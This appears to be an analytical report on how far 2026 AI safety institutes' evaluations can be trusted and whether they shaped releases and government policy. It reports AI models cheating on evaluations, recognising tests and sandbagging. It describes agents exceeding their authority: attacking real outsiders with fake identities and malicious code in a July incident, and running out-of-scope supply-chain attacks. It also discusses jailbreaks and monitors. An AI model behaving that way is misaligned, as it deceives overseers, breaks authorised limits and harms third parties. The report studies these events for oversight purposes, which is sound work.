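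There is also no sign that the rise has continued at the same pace. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours and often developed jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Another 40-fold rise would have taken the time from six hours to 240. These tests may have covered different kinds of request from those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 testers a great deal of inside information, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But they show that skilled testers can still break a model's safeguards in a few hours.

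The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but how much this matters depends on the attacker. A safeguard that takes hours to break may be as good as a perfect one against a casual user who would give up after ten minutes. An organised group can spend those hours, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer notices.

### Has a finding ever stopped a release?

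There is no publicly documented case of an institute's finding alone delaying or cancelling a model's release. A developer may have quietly postponed a launch to deal with an institute's report, but none has said so.

Even a serious finding may not prevent a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although UK AISI had broken its cyber safeguards in every round of testing and expected to do so again. OpenAI argued that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and said it aimed to make finding one take considerable time and effort. It also relied on other protections, such as suspending suspicious accounts, which may stop an attacker who gets past a filter. If that reasoning is sound, OpenAI could take UK AISI's findings seriously and still release the model.

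The American government delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI, the government's own testing body, was only peripherally involved, so it seems not to have been the reason for the delay.

The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 comes closer to a counterexample. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the American government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and that it could comply only by removing access for everyone. Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, gives the date as June 12, three days after Anthropic published the card. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak.

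It is unclear where that evidence came from. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence, and attributed the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. If CAISI discovered the jailbreak and officials acted because of it, this would be the strongest known case of an institute's finding leading to a model's withdrawal. On present evidence, the government was responsible for the withdrawal, but how much CAISI contributed is unknown.

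A developer's own tests have had a clearer effect. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

The difference may partly depend on the kind of problem. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by changing a filter and still launch on time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A model that exceeds its authority may need more training, which takes longer and may not work. An institute that mostly looks for jailbreaks will therefore tend to find problems that developers can at least try to fix before launch, however good its testing is.

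OpenAI's decision also shows that a company will sometimes give up a release when it believes its own results. UK AISI can give a developer evidence that might lead to the same decision, but there is no public example yet where its evidence clearly did.

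## How far can the institutes' tests be trusted?

If an institute's test misses a dangerous ability, a developer who relies on the result may release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the test overstates an ability, officials may issue a false alarm, and people may ignore the next warning.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, first set out these doubts in full in *Under the radar?* (2024), based on expert interviews and a review of research. Its researchers thought evaluations were useful but could not establish on their own that a model was safe. A model might have seen the test questions in training, which would inflate its score. Results from a laboratory might not predict what happens when people use the model. Red teaming took a lot of skilled labour, and there was no agreed method for it.

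Evaluators can partly address the problem of leaked questions by keeping the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI produced with CAISI. Scale withheld the questions from model developers because models tend to overfit to widely shared tests, learning the test rather than the skill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's other objections are harder to answer, and newer models raise further problems.

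### Models that cheat

In UK AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a flag, a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. The rules limit how it may do so. A model that looks up the answer online or attacks the testing software may get the flag without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating had attempted it.

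GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so UK AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train their models.

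To get these figures, the institute used another AI model to read the record of each run and flag rule-breaking. Staff checked this monitor against examples of cheating they had found by hand. It can still miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. When asked, the tested models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

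Staff also read the records by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. UK AISI says that, as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated any of its published results. It can't rule out a cheat that both the monitor and the staff missed, but the effect on scores is probably small for large sets of tasks. If the monitor missed one attempt in five, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate would be just under 16%, and about 3% of its runs would contain an attempt the monitor had missed. Even if all of those attempts succeeded and the staff missed them too, the model's score would be only about three percentage points too high. An unnoticed cheat would matter much more in a single hard exercise that no model had solved before.

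Checking whether a model cheated takes time, and an institute may have only a short period to test a model before release. Cheating can make a result unusable. UK AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it treats the situation as real, but in only 5% when it detects signs of a test. If it detects those signs in four out of five test runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in 8% of runs and badly underestimate the risk.

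Agents can find plenty of clues about where they are running. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent had the information it would have needed to behave differently there than elsewhere, though this doesn't show that it would have done so.

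Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company told readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on how the model responds to being evaluated.

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten ways to detect it, in exercises where one side tries to hide a model's ability and the other tries to uncover it. For now, a test where a model does something dangerous is much more informative than one where it behaves well.

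### How much computing effort is enough?

A model's score depends on how long the testers let it work. They usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, because long runs are expensive. UK AISI found that raising the caps changed AI agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. In a study with the security company Irregular, it concluded that evaluators need high token caps to understand what recent models can do in a cyberattack.

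Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. An institute that can make only one attempt will probably see the model fail, while an attacker who can make 50 has about a 92% chance of at least one success.

UK AISI's hardest hacking test shows how much a spending cap can affect results. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run cost about $50 in tokens, but the median cost was $168. If UK AISI had capped spending at $100 a run, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures.

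Time limits have a similar effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using and monitoring the model. Anthropic found it hard to test long tasks on networked computers in 24 hours. Most institutes would face the same limit before a release.

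*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a successful run a lower bound on capability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failed run may only mean that the testers stopped too early. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where more runs would add little. This saves money for the tasks that need it, but the institute still has to guess how much a real attacker would spend.

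### From a simulated network to a real attack

Even a correct lower bound applies only to the task the testers set. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than UK AISI had intended, though the models still had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's acknowledgement that the models had in effect started inside a compromised network. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what the models can do after a break-in, but little about whether they could break in from outside. The next version will test both starting points.

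The comparison between models is more reliable, because UK AISI tested them under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That is good evidence that hacking ability improved, even if the exercise was easier than its designers intended.

A real attacker would have more to overcome. UK AISI tested the models without the safeguards that public versions have, and it pointed out that an attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team watching it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise cautions that evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Because of the Zero Energy result, the paper still tells organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

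The gap is wider in chemistry, where much of the testing consists of questions and answers. The best models got about 67% of the DualChem questions right, according to FedScoop. Scale aims to measure how much a model helps a novice beyond what that person already knows, but a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could follow it, obtain the materials or carry out the procedure safely. Testers could learn more by having novices attempt a similar but harmless procedure, some with a model's help and some without. Such trials take months, and the model may no longer be at the frontier when they finish.

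The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection about laboratory results therefore still stands. Attacking UK AISI's simulated networks is much closer to a real attack than answering a list of questions, but no published study has established how well success in these simulations predicts real-world harm.

### Do differences in method matter?

Critics also complain that the institutes use different methods, so nobody can compare their results. UK AISI's findings on computing effort support this. If two institutes test the same model with different token caps, one may report that the model can carry out an attack and the other that it can't, even if neither has made a mistake.

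The institutes' main reply is that their international network is agreeing on common practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in July. The document covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, adjust a test until the model performs as well as it can, and keep records. Its section on comparability covers both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, so it directly addresses the problem of different caps.

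It is too early to know whether the institutes will follow the guidance, and the network still has to agree on practices for testing agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Cheating, models recognizing that they are being tested, and token caps cause the most trouble in these tests. Several members ran joint tests of agents in 2025, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, so they have some shared experience to work from.

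If every institute used the same test, a flaw in it would give them all the same wrong answer. It would probably be most useful for institutes to report their settings in the same way but keep designing some of their own tests. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on weapons or jailbreaks.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

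Testing can also put people outside the laboratory at risk. In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and that the margin had been narrow.

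Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore acted beyond its instructions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

UK AISI had chosen some of the conditions that made this possible. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it usually did in cyber tests. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a setup error made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran. The activity began on July 25. A general security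 alert revealed it on July 28, and staff then shut the runs down within an hour.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summed up the episode by saying that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute had warning signs. Its study of cheating, published four days before the activity began, described the agent whose cheating had set off a security alert. By then, it was also publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. UK AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

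Developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude reached the internet during cyber evaluations. The company's evaluation partner had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it. UK AISI had granted access on purpose, so its mistake was more one of judgement than of engineering.

### What the October follow-ups changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, said the institute had made the three changes it promised: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs evaluations and the environments they run in. The institute had help from the National Cyber Security Centre and was resuming most of its testing.

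The institute ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so it did change its practice in at least that case. This made the test safer but less realistic, since a real attacker could go online for tools and information. The setup error in Zero Energy suggests that the institute still has a problem with misconfigured tests, since similar errors had affected the July incident and the impossible task in its study of cheating.

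The second follow-up, on October 23, changed what the incident seemed to show about Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. They found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Taken alone, that reasoning could have been an innocent mistake, which would make the incident less alarming.

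The researchers also edited the summary of events they gave the model to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If the model had attacked only because it believed that nobody real was involved, the edit should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

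Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays began when the original agent was already well on its way to the attack, so the 83% figure does not estimate how often the model would do this from the start. The company and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models did better. Developers may have trained those models better, or the models may have recognised the test.

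### Did the testing create a risk or reveal one?

The case against UK AISI is strong on the first point. The people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and these runs would not have endangered them if the institute had restricted internet access. The models were also in configurations the public couldn't buy. UK AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

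But the institute didn't instruct the agents to deceive anyone, and the replays show that the behaviour did not come from just one badly written prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Developers and trusted customers increasingly let agents work for long periods with internet access, so a tendency to harm outsiders to reach a goal could matter well beyond an institute's cyber tests. UK AISI also published what had happened, contacted those affected and planned an independent review by METR.

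UK AISI learned something important about Mythos 5, but exposed strangers to an avoidable risk in doing so. It deserves more credit for the investigation than for the discovery, which it made by accident while measuring something else. It is also unclear how much the discovery added, because several developers reported similar incidents in 2026 and Anthropic said its internal monitoring would have flagged this behaviour immediately.

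A later test shows that the institute could study the problem without involving outsiders. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, institute staff simulated hacking tests like those in which agents had misbehaved, using Petri, a tool in which language models play every part of the environment. The results appear in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

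The rate for Astra, the newer model, was more than four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

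The 29.2% figure does not measure how likely Astra is to attack someone in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards should block such behaviour. UK AISI named simulation awareness as the test's main limitation. If Astra realised that the test was a simulation, it may have attacked more freely than it would in a real setting, or held back because it suspected that someone was watching. This could also distort the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if one model is better at spotting simulations. Still, the attacks are hard to dismiss as harmless play, because in the July investigation Mythos 5 kept attacking despite having been given good evidence that its target was real.

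UK AISI modelled these simulations on past incidents and thinks it can greatly expand the method. The simulations can show whether a new model repeats a known failure. In a warning quoted by Help Net Security, the institute said evaluators must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called "an urgent and open technical question".

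## Do governments know more, and decide differently, because of the institutes?

UK AISI describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. If an institute's main job is to inform government, it could be worth its budget even if developers ignored its reports. But the government would have to learn something it would otherwise have missed, and somebody would have to act differently as a result. There is much stronger evidence that governments have learned such things than that anyone has acted differently because of them.

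### What the British government could find out for itself

In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair recalled that in June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, who advised the secretary of state. By the time of the report, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which gave it direct access to people who assess threats to the country. The staffing comparison probably understates the government's initial expertise, because it covers only one department and GCHQ has its own technical specialists.

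The institute's first tests were fairly simple. In April 2024 it tested models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. Two years later it had more than 100 technical staff, tested unreleased models and built simulated networks for them to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers also used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. That work gave the government some direct experience of how useful the models are to defenders.

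The AI Security Institute published part of what it has learned in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 systems. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40% over two years. Models also far outscored human experts on the institute's biology questions, where the experts scored 38%.

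A government without an institute could have learned some of this from system cards or from nonprofit testers such as METR, but it would have struggled to get the same tests run on competing companies' models for two years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is therefore a gain for officials and members of parliament who have no access to the models. But it is hard to trace any decision to the report, partly because the department did not intend it to recommend policies.

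### Mythos Preview in April 2026

The clearest case of ministers using a particular result began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. According to the think tank CEPA, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

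The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, where the model had to find hidden flags, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network, which takes many steps in the right order. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence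 about its skill with industrial equipment.

The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had got it inside. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Some readers missed these limits and overstated the finding. CEPA, for example, wrote that the institute had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure".

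On April 15, two days after the findings came out, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told them that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. They asked every business to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, and rehearse the response to a serious incident
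- get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections such as software updates
- follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, and join its free service that warns organisations of potential attacks

The cyber centre, part of GCHQ, provided most of the practical help. It runs Cyber Essentials and had recently published a joint post with UK AISI on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for it. It later published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. This division of labour is sensible because UK AISI knows what the models can do and the cyber centre already advises businesses.

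The British government therefore went from a test result to a public warning in two days. But the test mainly gave ministers a reason to repeat existing advice more urgently. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the steps were the same ones the government recommended against traditional attacks, and the cyber security bill they mentioned was already before Parliament. They set no target for how many businesses should follow the advice. A sharp rise in Cyber Essentials certificates after April would be some evidence that the warning worked.

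Ministers might have written the letter even without the institute. Anthropic had already called the model dangerous and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one of their arguments, that the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe even though it did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Without its own tests, the government would have had to choose between a company with a product to promote and its critics. UK AISI gave the government independent evidence of what the model could do, though not of how much harm would follow.

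### Eight months, then four

Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses in their letter that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

To measure this, UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of a set of cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double.

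According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The table applies each doubling time to a 16-minute horizon.

| Source of the figure | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year |
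|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times | 128 minutes |

It is unclear how ministers arrived at four months. When UK AISI explained its estimates in May, it gave no cyber figure that low, but it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Ministers may have used that number or a newer cyber estimate that the institute never published. They also did not mention that the institute had measured a narrow set of tasks, so a reader could easily take the claim to mean that AI becomes twice as dangerous every four months.

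UK AISI's estimates of how fast AI cyber capabilities were growing proved too slow twice in about half a year. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) treated this as evidence that these capabilities were growing faster than anyone expected. The institute cautions that its curves are not predictions, but many people who plan cyber defences would have used the eight-month figure in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* because they need some idea of what is coming. By February the institute's staff no longer believed that figure, but the public seems to have first heard of a faster rate from ministers in April.

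UK AISI, which Britain founded to minimise surprise, has a mixed record here. It did not foresee the jump, but it measured it within days of Anthropic's announcement and said openly that its earlier trends had failed. Without such measurements, a government might have kept planning for the slower rate for much longer.

The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result. But only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to show the limits of its abilities. There is good evidence that progress is fast, but the exact rate could easily change again.

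Individual findings also went out of date quickly. By May UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. An official who had read only the April evaluation would have thought the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

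### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor users and ban suspicious ones. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded an equally capable open-weight model. Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare, and a government that knows roughly how long this will take can plan better.

UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in mid-2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months,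 down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. UK AISI warned against relying on such calculations, because its results don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce April's unusually large jumps. The estimate also comes from a handful of models, and the true lag may be a little shorter because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight ones.

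Even as a rough guide, four to seven months is a short time for a government. In April Kendall and Jarvis said a National Cyber Action Plan would appear shortly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, gave the plan's release date as December 9. That is nearly eight months after the ministers' letter, longer than UK AISI's highest estimate of the lag. The cyber security bill that was before Parliament in April had still not passed. Britain had changed its prime minister and broken up a department in July, which may explain some of the delay. But this is the best evidence that the institute's measurements sped up the government's warnings more than its action plan or legislation.

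### What is a warning worth?

An invented example can show how much a test is worth to a government. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Warning businesses causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents all the harm. If the model is dangerous and nobody warns them, the loss is 4 units.

Without a test, ministers can either warn businesses about every such model, for a loss of 1 each time, or stay silent, for an average loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. They should stay silent because the average loss is lower, even though this means accepting an occasional disaster.

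A perfect test lets ministers warn only when the model is dangerous, which cuts the average loss to 0.2. The test is therefore worth 0.6. The table compares this test with one that misses half the dangerous models but never raises a false alarm, and with a perfect test that ministers ignore.

| Situation | Calculation | Average cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 | none |
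| Perfect test | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Test that misses half the dangers | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Perfect test that ministers ignore | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

An institute can be useful without flawless methods, because a test that misses half the dangers is still worth half as much as a perfect one. But even a perfect test has no value, at least to ministers, if its results never change what they do.

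The value also depends on what ministers believed beforehand. If p is the chance they give to the model being dangerous, a perfect test is worth:

Value = min(1, 4p) − p

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice without a test, and the second is the expected loss with one. The test is worth most at p = 0.25, when warning businesses and not warning them would otherwise be equally good choices for ministers. If Anthropic had already convinced ministers that Mythos Preview was 90% likely to be dangerous, they would have warned businesses anyway, and UK AISI's test would have been worth only 0.1. If the sceptics had persuaded them that the probability was 20%, the test would have been worth 0.6. Outsiders don't know what Kendall and Jarvis believed before they saw the results, so they can't tell which value is closer to the truth.

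The example assumes that a warning prevents all harm, which is optimistic because the April letter could only ask businesses to act. If a warning prevented half the harm, a perfect test would cut the average cost from 0.8 to 0.6, so it would be worth 0.2.

### Washington in mid-2026

The American government may have come close to ignoring CAISI's evaluations when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

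The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, formally made that decision. According to Transformer, the real contest was between people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and none worked for CAISI. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

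Other events that spring suggest that CAISI had little standing. In April the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so Congress and the public lost a source of information even if officials still received the results.

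UK AISI's advantage over CAISI may lie more in its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ had served as its interim director. CAISI had no obvious equivalent. A lack of skill at CAISI probably doesn't explain the difference, since Transformer wrote that it was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

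The evidence that officials ignored CAISI isn't conclusive. Transformer's account of the centre's role relied partly on two unnamed sources, and officials can read an evaluation without inviting CAISI to the meeting. CEPA reports that the United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June, so the government may know more than outsiders can tell. Officials might also have understood CAISI's results but decided on other grounds, such as their relations with Anthropic.

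If officials did ignore the results, they could have restricted the models too much or too little. In the invented example, ignoring a test meant missing a warning, but here the administration restricted the models. Anthropic maintained that the government had evidence only of a narrow jailbreak. If the company was right, a test that officials trusted might have spared its customers an unnecessary shutdown. Nobody has published what CAISI found, so we can't tell whether using its results would have led to a better decision.

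A president's general attitude to AI probably affects government decisions more than any single evaluation does. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts the British prime minister's call for international guardrails with President Trump's dismissal of them. Both leaders had a government institute testing frontier models.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

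The most prominent use of UK AISI's advice so far came on November 30, 2026. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was making his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He read them passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The letter was dated November 29, and he had it published on the afternoon of the hearing.

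The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

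Burnham plainly used the advice, because he quoted it as the basis for his main warning. It is harder to tell which of his decisions it caused. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The letter may have prompted both. But he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and his office credited those conversations alongside the institute's advice. He might also have made up his mind earlier and wanted a letter he could quote. Drafts of the announcement from before that weekend would help settle this.

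Some of his other measures had different causes. The Budget had already put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences after an attack the previous week forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Ministers had told businesses to check their defences in April, but the government ordered this review of its own defences only after the attack. Burnham told MPs that the government had prepared for such an attack and that nothing suggested the attackers had taken personal data.

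Burnham also learned about AI from other people. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet. He was now "extremely relieved" that he had, and credited Narayan with greatly improving the government's understanding of AI. Narayan was responsible for AI policy, so some of what he passed on presumably came from the institute, but outsiders can't tell how much.

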